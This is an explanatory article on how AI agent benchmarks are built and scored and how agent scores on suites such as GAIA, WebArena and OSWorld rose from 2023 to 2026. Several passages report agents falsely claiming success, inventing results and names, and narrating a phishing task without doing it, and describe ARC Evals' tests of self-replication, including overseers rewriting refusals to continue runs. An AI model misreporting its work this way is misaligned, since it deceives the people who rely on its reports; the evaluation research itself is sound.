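# How the measured capability of AI agents changed, 2023–2026

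## How AI agents are tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. In 2023 the best models solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a new test of software repair, and about 14% of those in WebArena, a new test of web browsing. By November 2026 the strongest agents could finish software tasks that take a human expert a working day or more. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the upper limit at tasks that take about a working week.

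An agent's score depends on several parts of the test procedure, and changing one of them can shift the score as much as using a new model does.

### One run, step by step

A task suite, also called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, one task might involve an online shop whose product page crashes whenever a product has no reviews. The agent starts with a description of the crash, a request to fix it, and a copy of the shop's code on an isolated computer.

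The model inside the agent produces only text, so it cannot open or change that code directly. Its first output includes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, in this case to search the files for the word "rating". The program around the model, called the scaffold, picks out the request, runs the search and adds the result to a running record. It then feeds the record back to the model, whose next output contains the next tool call. The search has found a function that divides a product's total stars by its number of reviews, so a product without reviews makes it divide by zero. One call opens the file, another inserts a line that returns zero when there are no reviews, and a third runs a short script that used to trigger the crash. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind an early scaffold for software repair, divides the work into similar steps of finding the faulty lines, editing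 them and testing the change.

If the script still crashes, the error message goes into the record and the loop continues. If not, the model submits its repair. A run also ends when it reaches the scaffold's limit on time or text. After the run, a grader decides whether the agent did the task. The grader can be a test, a script, a model or a person. For software, it is usually a set of tests that the agent never saw. The repaired code must pass the tests that the original code failed, and it must still pass the ones that the original code passed, so a repair that breaks another part of the program is rejected. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite of this type, has 500 tasks. All are real issue reports from twelve Python projects, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems.

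Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial, the full record of the attempt its transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, a booking agent may end by saying it made a reservation that isn't in the airline's database.

### Why the scaffold changes the score

A scaffold supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and limits, and designers differ on how much of this a model needs. *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares several designs. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. SWE-agent adds special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of steps in which the model locates the bug, repairs it and validates the fix.

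The choice of scaffold affects a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 264 of the 500 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 316 with SWE-agent and its tools, a difference of ten percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a related suite, SWE-bench Pro, in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Both differences are larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as meaningful progress in models.

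An agent's score depends partly on its tools, which allow some ways of finding an answer and rule out others. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code of published studies and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how one model, Claude Opus 4.6, found its answers in two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the printed output of unmodified code and only 3% from images of graphs. In CORE-Agent, the shares were 21% and 31%. CORE-Agent's lower accuracy is largely due to failures when the model used fallback methods such as reading images of graphs.

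Newer models may depend less on the scaffold, at least for software. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by only two points between mini-SWE-agent and the vendor's own scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold mainly affected how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) they used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

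*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench to 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a suite of web-browsing tasks. The lower figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, a leaderboard for web agents that uses only one scaffold may be a poor guide to which model is better.

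Small samples also make scores noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench suite and changed only the scaffold. The score moved by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Single-trial noise alone was 0.133, or two tasks.

A published score measures a model and its scaffold together. To compare models, evaluators can use the same scaffold for all of them or look for the one that suits each model best. METR does the latter. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose and adjust a scaffold for a new model on a small development set before running the main tasks.

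### What graders catch and what they miss

Hidden tests are fast and inexpensive to run, and they give the same result no matter who runs them. But they accept only the exact results they specify. In the shop example, the agent made the function return zero. If the tests required an empty value and the instruction never mentioned it, that sound repair would fail. A flawed repair can pass just as easily, because tests cover only what their author thought of. It may be clumsy or break something that nobody tests.

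A script usually grades agents that use websites and office programs by checking the final state of the system. In WebArena, for example, the script checks for an order in the shop's records rather than relying on the confirmation page. This method ignores the path the agent took, which is mostly an advantage because agents often find valid routes that no designer planned. But the designer also decides which end states count. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure. The script also misses damage outside the part of the system it inspects.

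When a question has one correct answer, the grader can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. This method can reject a correct answer because of its formatting (a CORE-Bench grader rejected 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…), and it gives full marks to a lucky guess.

None of these methods can grade open-ended work such as a market survey. An evaluator can instead give the result to a second language model, along with a rubric. A model judge can handle free-form text and thousands of runs, but it may grade the same work differently each time, and it may accept a fluent report that contains a false figure. Anthropic advises frequently comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts and allowing the judge to answer "Unknown".

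Evaluators calibrate model judges against human review. Human review is slow and expensive, and experts disagree with each other, but sometimes there is no alternative. In November 2026, for example, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, they found none good enough to use.

Many evaluators combine methods. On METR's software tasks, for example, automatic scoring comes first. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs in which the agent may have earned its score without doing the task, and several people review the flagged runs before their results count.

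### One attempt or several

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's output varies even when its input does not. The plain success rate, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. Two other measures use repeated attempts. Under pass@k a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds; under pass^k, only if all k succeed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

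pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of four attempts, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so it succeeds at least once 99% of the time. The chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24%. An evaluator could truthfully report 99%, 70% or 24% for this agent.

Real suites mix easy tasks with hard ones, and this changes the arithmetic. METR gives an example from tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third is a coin toss, the average success rate is 50%, but the repeated-attempt scores are far from those of an agent with a 50% chance on every task:

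| Agent | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| A third certain, a third even, a third hopeless | 50% | 65% | 35% |

In the last row, extra attempts cannot raise the score above two thirds. An agent's average alone is not enough to determine its reliability.

Best-of-several scoring makes sense where it is easy to identify a good attempt, for instance by running tests the user already has. Without such a check, a user given four repairs does not know which one works. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), by Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, criticizes the measure. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends pass^k, since users expect the right behavior every time.

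Best-of-several scores also appear under other names. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each reach 100% on CORE-Bench if one picks the best scaffold for each task. This means each model solved every task with at least one scaffold, but picking that scaffold requires knowing which attempts were correct.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is how well people do on the same tasks as the agents, measured by their success rate or the time they need. Without one, a score of 60% is hard to interpret. METR measures time. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one, two and four hours average to two hours.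 METR uses these averages to calculate an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, according to a fitted curve. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The timings have biases in both directions. METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need, because contractors start without prior familiarity with the task. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If three people try a task and only the quickest finishes, the task looks quicker than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that counting the failures raises agents' time horizons by 28–47%. Very long tasks may not be timed at all, and most of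 the human times in METR's November 2026 suite are estimates.

Some evaluators judge agents by a standard of quality instead of a length of time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard the group sets for its employees. None of the models met that standard.

### Floor effects, saturation and contamination

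A test suite can distinguish between agents only if they can solve some of its tasks but not others. When nearly all the tasks are too hard, scores cluster near zero, which is called the floor effect. On a suite of 50 tasks, an agent with a 2% chance of solving each task has a 36% chance of solving none, while an agent with a 1% chance on each has a 61% chance of solving none, so a single run will often fail to tell them apart. Partial credit for intermediate steps helps. A score of zero on a task may also mean that the task itself is faulty. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a current model fails in all of 100 attempts is usually broken.

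Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that a better agent has little room to score higher. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a suite of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity suite. The highest achievable score can be below 100% if some tasks are broken and can't be solved. Near the maximum, a large improvement in ability may raise the score by just a point or two, because only the hardest tasks remain.

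Saturation also affects time horizons. In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR later labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) presented results from a new suite with longer tasks.

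High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of a suite's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its issues come from public projects, where anyone can read the accepted fix. A model trained on a later copy that includes the fix may reproduce it from memory. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because most developers do not publish their training data. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and for open models it uses only hosting companies that retain no data.

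Answers can leak through the scaffold too. τ-bench includes an agent that puts worked examples into the model's prompt, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites another team's finding that some of these examples overlap with the test tasks. That team excluded the scaffold from its analysis. Contaminated training data is harder to fix because the evaluator cannot remove the answers from the model and has to find new tasks.

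## The first agent task suites and their near-zero scores, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that month a programmer built it into AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold that gives the model a goal and lets it run unattended. Such agents attracted a lot of public interest, but there was little systematic measurement of what they could do. SWE-bench and WebArena came out that year, as did four suites with a wider range of tasks. Agents scored close to zero on the longest tasks in them and better, sometimes much better, on the short ones.

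### Twelve tasks on the way to autonomy

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, wanted to know how far agents were from sustaining themselves without human help, which would mean earning money, renting computers with it, installing copies of themselves there, and changing course when a plan fails. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) picked twelve tasks that they considered easier than this, so an agent that failed most of them would be very unlikely to manage all of it. The hardest tasks were fine-tuning an open model to handle longer texts and carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

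Three of the four agents ran on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest agent had only a command line. The others could also browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of themselves. An overseer watched each run and graded it as complete, partially complete or not complete, using written criteria for the task. Overseers generally gave no help, but they intercepted outgoing emails. They also rewrote refusals so that the run could continue, because the study was about ability rather than willingness.

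The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs and partially completed it in three. All four agents found a password in a file system, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, two placed a phone call through an online service, and one listed the BBC's ten most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture. The best agent completed four tasks and the worst completed one. The study has no human baseline.

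The password task takes a few commands. The agent searches the files for a given email address, sees the results at once, and finishes when it finds the right file. The Claude agent had more trouble with a harder, longer task, in which it had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart within five minutes if it ever stopped. It sensibly installed a scheduler and wrote a restart script, but it guessed the location of the scaffold's program instead of checking it. It then tried to test the script by shutting the program down. The program on that computer was a dummy, but if it had been real, the agent would have switched itself off and left behind a restart script that pointed to the wrong place.

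### Eight environments and 27 models

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on 1,091 problems, using the same simple scaffold for each, which prompts the model for a thought and an action at every turn. The problems come from eight environments. Three involve code or data: an operating system, a database and a knowledge graph, which is a large store of linked facts. Three are games: a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles and household chores in a text simulation. The last two are an online shop and a set of websites. A typical problem takes between 5 and 35 turns.

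Programs graded the agents, and the measure varied by environment. For the operating system, the database and the chores, the score was a success rate. For the puzzles it was the share of the hidden story the agent guessed, and for the websites it was the share of individual steps the agent got right. To combine these scores, Liu and colleagues divided a model's score in each environment by the average over all 27 models, then averaged the eight ratios to get an overall score. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household chores against an average of 13%, a ratio of 6. In the online shop it scored 61.1 against 30.7, a ratio of about 2. Its overall score was 4.01.

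The eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the 19 open ones 0.51. The best open model, Meta's CodeLlama-34b, reached 0.96, and nine of the open models completed no household chores. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test open models above 70 billion parameters, so size may explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, though, since the 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored almost the same (0.77 and 0.78).

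GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 means that it did about four times as well as an average model in a weak field. The score does not measure how close GPT-4 came to solving the suite, and there is no human baseline for comparison. The raw scores are more useful here. GPT-4 scored 42.4% on the operating system tasks, 32.0% on the database tasks and 16.6% on the puzzles.

### Research experiments and everyday questions

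*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a test of machine-learning research. Agents were given a goal, a dataset and usually some starter code, and could edit files and run experiments. One of the 15 tasks was to improve a program that classifies small images. For most tasks, a script counted the final result as a success if it improved on the starter code's result by more than 10%, so agents were compared with a simple program rather than with a human researcher.

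GPT-4 had eight runs at each task, with at most 30 actions per run. It succeeded in close to 90% of runs on a well-known dataset of scientific papers, between 0 and 30% on data-science competitions launched in the previous ten months, and none on BabyLM, an open research challenge in which the agent trains a small language model. GPT-4's training data may well have included solutions for the older datasets, while the newer tasks were released too late to be included. The newer tasks were also harder, so the gap cannot be attributed to memorization alone.

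*GAIA* instead uses questions that are easy for people. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 of them with paid annotators. A simple one asks how many patients a certain clinical trial enrolled, according to a US government website. The annotator who wrote it needed eight minutes and eight steps to reach the answer, 90. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions take between five and ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number. A script compares the agent's answer with the stored one, allowing for small differences in format, and gives no partial credit for the work behind a wrong answer.

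| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average time for people | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |

Across all levels, GPT-4 with plugins scored about 15% and people scored 92%. Both figures are somewhat high. Plugins were add-on tools for ChatGPT, and the researchers picked the most suitable ones for each question by hand, whereas an unattended agent would have had to pick its own. The human score comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and it excludes questions found to be ambiguous. The annotators were also not representative of the public, since their listed academic backgrounds start at a bachelor's degree. These factors could not explain the 77-point gap.

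### How the agents failed

The same few problems appear in all the studies that examined the agents' runs. One was lost context. Models could take in much less text than they can now, so scaffolds had to discard some of it. AgentBench's scaffold deleted the oldest messages to keep the conversation under roughly 3,500 tokens, and household chores took 35 turns on average. The ARC Evals agents that could delegate also lost information, because they often sent a subtask to a fresh copy without the passwords it needed, apparently without accounting for the fact that the copy had no access to them.

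Agents also repeated themselves. For one of the four ARC Evals agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. In AgentBench, 82.5% of puzzle runs and 67.9% of knowledge-graph runs used up their turns or got stuck in repetition. The test settings may have made this worse, because both teams ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, which left little randomness to break a loop.

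Many runs failed because the agent gave an invalid command. Across the models in AgentBench, 53.3% of database runs ended because the output was in the wrong format, and 64.1% of household runs ended because the agent chose an action that was not on the list of allowed actions. These averages include many small open models.

Agents recovered poorly from errors, often because they misdiagnosed them. Kinniment and colleagues describe agents that blamed invalid credentials for an error when the cause was a mistake in their own code or missing software. On the image task in MLAgentBench, 40% of Claude 1 runs got stuck debugging a change the agent itself had made.

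Some agents also falsely claimed success. In another 20% of the Claude 1 runs on the image task, the agent invented knowledge or results, such as an improvement from code it had never run. One agent reported an accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement on the baseline, although the baseline was 51.80%, as recorded directly above in its own notes. An ARC Evals agent made up the names and email addresses of new employees at a company, and another narrated the steps of the phishing task without carrying them out. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly avoided invention and endless debugging on the image task, and that it failed more often because of a bad initial plan.

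### Small errors over many steps

An agent that is good at single steps can still fail at long tasks. If a task has n steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
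|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The agent in the middle row looks useful in a short demonstration but nearly useless on a long job. A small increase in the per-step success rate, from 95% to 99%, raises the score by 18 points on 5-step tasks and by more than 50 points on 50-step tasks.

GAIA's results fit this pattern fairly well. If Level 1 questions take 5 steps, GPT-4's score of 30.3% with plugins implies a success rate of 79% per step. The formula then predicts a score of 9.2% on 10-step questions, which are at the upper end of Level 2. GPT-4's actual Level 2 score was 9.7%. For 20-step questions the formula predicts 0.8%, or fewer than one correct answer on the 75 Level 3 questions. The step counts are rough and describe how people solved the questions, so the close match at Level 2 is partly luck.

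Real tasks differ from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower scores. Some mistakes do no harm, and an agent that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, which raises its score on 50-step tasks from 8% to 61%. This is why the loops and wrong diagnoses of 2023 lowered scores so much. But errors are not independent, and a wrong guess early on, like the location in the restart script, can spoil everything that follows.

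### What a score near zero could show

A low score could come from a weak model, a weak scaffold or a very strict test, and the 2023 studies contain evidence of all three.

The models were certainly part of the reason for the low scores. AgentBench ran every model in the same scaffold, and GPT-4 scored about four times as high as the best open model. In GAIA, GPT-4 answered none of the 75 Level 3 questions correctly, even with tools that people had picked for it. An agent with a 4% chance on each question would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all, so GPT-4's real success rate was probably below 4%.

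But scaffolds also lowered scores considerably. On Level 2 of GAIA, GPT-4 scored 2.6% without tools and 0.4% inside AutoGPT, a drop that Mialon and colleagues suspected came from AutoGPT's prompts and settings. In MLAgentBench, a research log meant to serve as the agent's memory lowered scores on easy tasks, and on the image task Claude 1 without the log outperformed GPT-4 with it. On AgentBench's website tasks, Claude 2 scored 0%, while the older Claude 1.3 scored 25%. A mismatch between Claude 2's usual output format and the required one seems a more likely cause than a complete loss of ability.

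To help separate a model's ability from the effects of the software around it, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) gave five models the same tools. The evaluation software needed a patch before Google's Gemini could combine its own search tool with the other tools, so even in 2026 a model could be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Test design could also produce zeros. One of the GPT-4 agents took more than a hundred actions on the phishing task, researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing web page and got stuck trying to put it online. It received the same grade as an agent that gave up on a task after one invalid command. Scoring each step separately gives a much higher figure. GPT-4 got 29% of the steps right in AgentBench's website tasks, but at ten steps per task that rate would leave almost no task complete. Some instructions were also incomplete. An MLAgentBench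 agent tried to increase a measure of prediction error because the task description did not specify that lower was better.

Some of the zero scores come from very few runs. GPT-4 failed at BabyLM in all eight attempts, but an agent with a 25% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 10% of the time.

### What observers concluded in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own, and that casual users of the same models were very unlikely to build agents that could do so without fine-tuning. They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, because scaffolds had received little research effort and might improve quickly, and nobody knew whether scores on such tasks would rise smoothly with larger models or jump. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release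 version, a hint that ordinary fine-tuning helps, since OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version only to be more helpful and less harmful. However, the pre-release version also had a much shorter context window, which may explain some of the difference.

The other teams were also cautious about current agents but open to future progress. Liu and colleagues did not consider even GPT-4 a practically usable agent, except on the household chores. Huang and colleagues saw a first sign that research agents were feasible, but thought reliable ones were a long way off. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to leave room for improvement for months "and perhaps years", and thought that solving it would be a milestone in AI research. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, described the evaluation of agents as being in its infancy. This was the soundest of these judgments, because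 much of each score depended on prompts, formats and cut-offs that nobody had yet studied.

### Later scores on the same suites

GAIA has the longest record. It has a validation set of 165 questions with public answers and a test set whose answers are private. In October 2024, *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported first place on the test set, at 40.53%, for an agent that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview with a web browser, a search engine and a file reader. In January 2025, a comparison table in *Eliza* (2025) listed an agent called Langfun at 49.33%.

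By June 3, 2026, an agent from the company CustomGPT.ai had the top score on the official GAIA leaderboard, with 93.36% on the test set. That was slightly above the 92% scored by people, and GPT-4 had scored 15% two and a half years earlier. On Levels 1, 2 and 3, the agent scored 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76%, compared with 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3% for people. The company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 89.80% for Level 3, a difference of one question. The leaderboard shows only the best run of each entry, so these scores are not averages over several runs.

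Scores on the validation set are lower, even though its answers are public. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, with Claude Opus 4. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reported 75.2% for a commercial agent called Leni, with one attempt per question and a 95% interval from 68.0% to 81.1%. *Agent Behavior as Code* (October 2026) reported 76.4%. The same agent scored 59.5% on an augmented version of GAIA with 378 tasks. Its score fell most at Level 1, from 86.8% to 62.0%, and did not fall at Level 3. Familiarity with the public questions would explain such a drop, but so would harder new questions. In 2026, an agent with a typical scaffold and one attempt per question therefore still scored well below people, while the best run of the best entry had caught up with them.

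The other suites have no comparable record. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) cut *MLAgentBench* to 13 tasks and tested newer models. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%, still ranging from 100% on some older datasets to 0% on some recent competitions. *MLE-bench* then tested machine-learning agents on a larger set of 75 past competitions, with human baselines. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Parts of AgentBench remain in use. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), a study of how agents learn from recorded runs, used AgentBench's household, operating-system, database and web-browsing tasks as test environments. ARC Evals, which had called its twelve tasks a pilot, later built larger suites under the name METR.

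## Agents on websites and desktop computers, 2023–2026

Most office work happens in programs that people operate with a mouse and keyboard. An agent that can do the same does not need a special connection to each program. The benchmarks with the longest records of this ability are WebArena, released in July 2023, and OSWorld, released in April 2024. The best agents initially scored 14% on WebArena and 12% on OSWorld. By August 2026, the top score on a repaired version of OSWorld was 90%, compared with 72% for people. The best WebArena agents were still a few points below people.

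### How an agent sees a page and acts on it

A model can receive a web page as code, an outline or a screenshot. The code is complete but very long, and much of it concerns layout. The outline, called the accessibility tree, lets screen readers read pages aloud to blind users. It lists each button, link and text field with its label, and a scaffold can number the entries. A screenshot is closer to what a person sees, but the model has to recognize a button and work out where it is.

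With a numbered outline, the model can simply output "click 1582", and the scaffold finds that element and clicks it. With a screenshot, the model has to give coordinates, such as 210 pixels from the left and 237 from the top, and a small error can land the click on the wrong spreadsheet cell. Typing, scrolling and switching tabs work much the same in both cases.

The outline misses whatever a page draws as a picture. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Microsoft's web version of Excel draws much of its interface this way, so an agent can't read the grid from the page's code. Some scaffolds therefore combine the outline with screenshots. The one described in *Agent S* (2024) gives the model a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and uses text recognition to add words that the tree lacks.

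### A WebArena task from instruction to grade

Zhou and colleagues' *WebArena* (2023) introduced working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum, a site for managing code and a map. The copies use open-source software and data from real sites, and testers run them on their own machines. Live sites would make it hard to compare agents tested in different months, because they change without notice and block automated visitors.

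In one of the 812 tasks, the agent is told to plan an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in one of the user's code repositories, but it isn't given the steps. It has to look up the museums on a copy of Wikipedia, find them on the map and compare the distances between them. Then it has to identify the right repository, open its README file, type in the route and save the change.

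The grading script checks the saved file for the expected route, so an agent that plans the correct route but doesn't save it fails.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks. Five computer science graduate students tried 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24% of them. About half of their failures were misreadings or incomplete work, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, so their score is weaker evidence that many tasks are impossible than *WebATLAS* (2025) suggests. Some tasks are faulty, though, and many researchers now use WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks.

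OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots, reached 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025. By mid-2026 the best result listed by Steel.dev, a company that tracks agent leaderboards, was 74.3%, four points below the students' score. It came from WebTactix, a scaffold running on the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2. The gap may remain partly because the leading developers have lost interest in WebArena. Neither OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra nor Google's page for Gemini 4 gives a WebArena score.

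VisualWebArena (January 2024) added 910 tasks that require looking at images, such as finding a product that matches a photo. GPT-4 completed 7% of them from text alone and 16% with vision, while people completed 89%. Mind2Web (June 2023) has more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers it a harder test of whether agents can cope with unfamiliar sites. Progress on it is harder to compare because the agent sees a recorded page instead of the live site and has to predict what a person did next, so a sensible alternative route counts as an error. AgentBench took its website tasks from Mind2Web, so GPT-4's 29% on them was a share of steps.

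### From the browser to the whole desktop

Xie and colleagues' *OSWorld* (2024) extended this kind of test to a full desktop computer. Its 369 tasks involve office programs, an image editor, a mail client, a code editor and the system settings, and some require several programs. A script prepares the files, the agent works with mouse and keyboard, and another script checks the result. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4 and read the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. GPT-4 scored about 5% with screenshots alone.

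In July 2025, OSWorld's makers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 problems in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable.

| Model or agent | Release or listing | Suite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with accessibility tree | April 2024 | OSWorld | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | OSWorld | 22.0% |
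| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | OSWorld | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% |
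| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% |

Xie and colleagues measured the GPT-4 score, and the next three rows are the developers' own figures. The scores for GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from besthub.dev's *OpenAI Skips GPT‑5.3, Launches GPT‑5.4*, and the score for Google's model comes from gentic.news' *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the two companies' documents. The last row comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the results that the OSWorld team has checked. In the team's own run, Fable 5 scored 86.0%, close to Anthropic's figure.

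Agents passed the human baseline of 72.36% around the start of 2026. Simular, the company behind Agent S, announced a score of 72.6% in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% two months later. Both scores beat the baseline by about one task out of 369, and chance alone can move a score on that many tasks by two points or more. GPT-5.5 and the models after it score clearly above the baseline.

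The human baseline is modest. It comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks, and who typically needed about two minutes per task. Someone who uses a spreadsheet program every day would probably do better. The students also worked on the original tasks, before the repairs, so some of their failures may have been caused by flaws in the tasks. Agents have overtaken competent newcomers on short tasks, which is a weaker result than overtaking office workers.

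### What raised the scores

Better scaffolds and longer runs account for some of the early gains. *Agent S* used a scaffold that splits a task into subtasks and retrieves notes from earlier runs. GPT-4o scored 20.6% on OSWorld with this scaffold and 11.2% with the standard one, given the same inputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

Vision improved far more over the whole period. In 2024, GPT-4 gained more from the accessibility tree than from the screenshot. Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard that allows neither the tree nor actions written as code. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only one part of this skill, locating a given control in a detailed screenshot of professional software. OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

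Developers also began to train models specifically to use computers. OpenAI attributed Operator's results to GPT-4o's vision combined with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. WebRL (2024), a smaller academic project, gives clearer evidence of the effect of this training because it compared the same model before and after. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite, while the much larger GPT-4 Turbo scored 17.6% without the training. However, Llama had practiced on the same simulated sites, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them.

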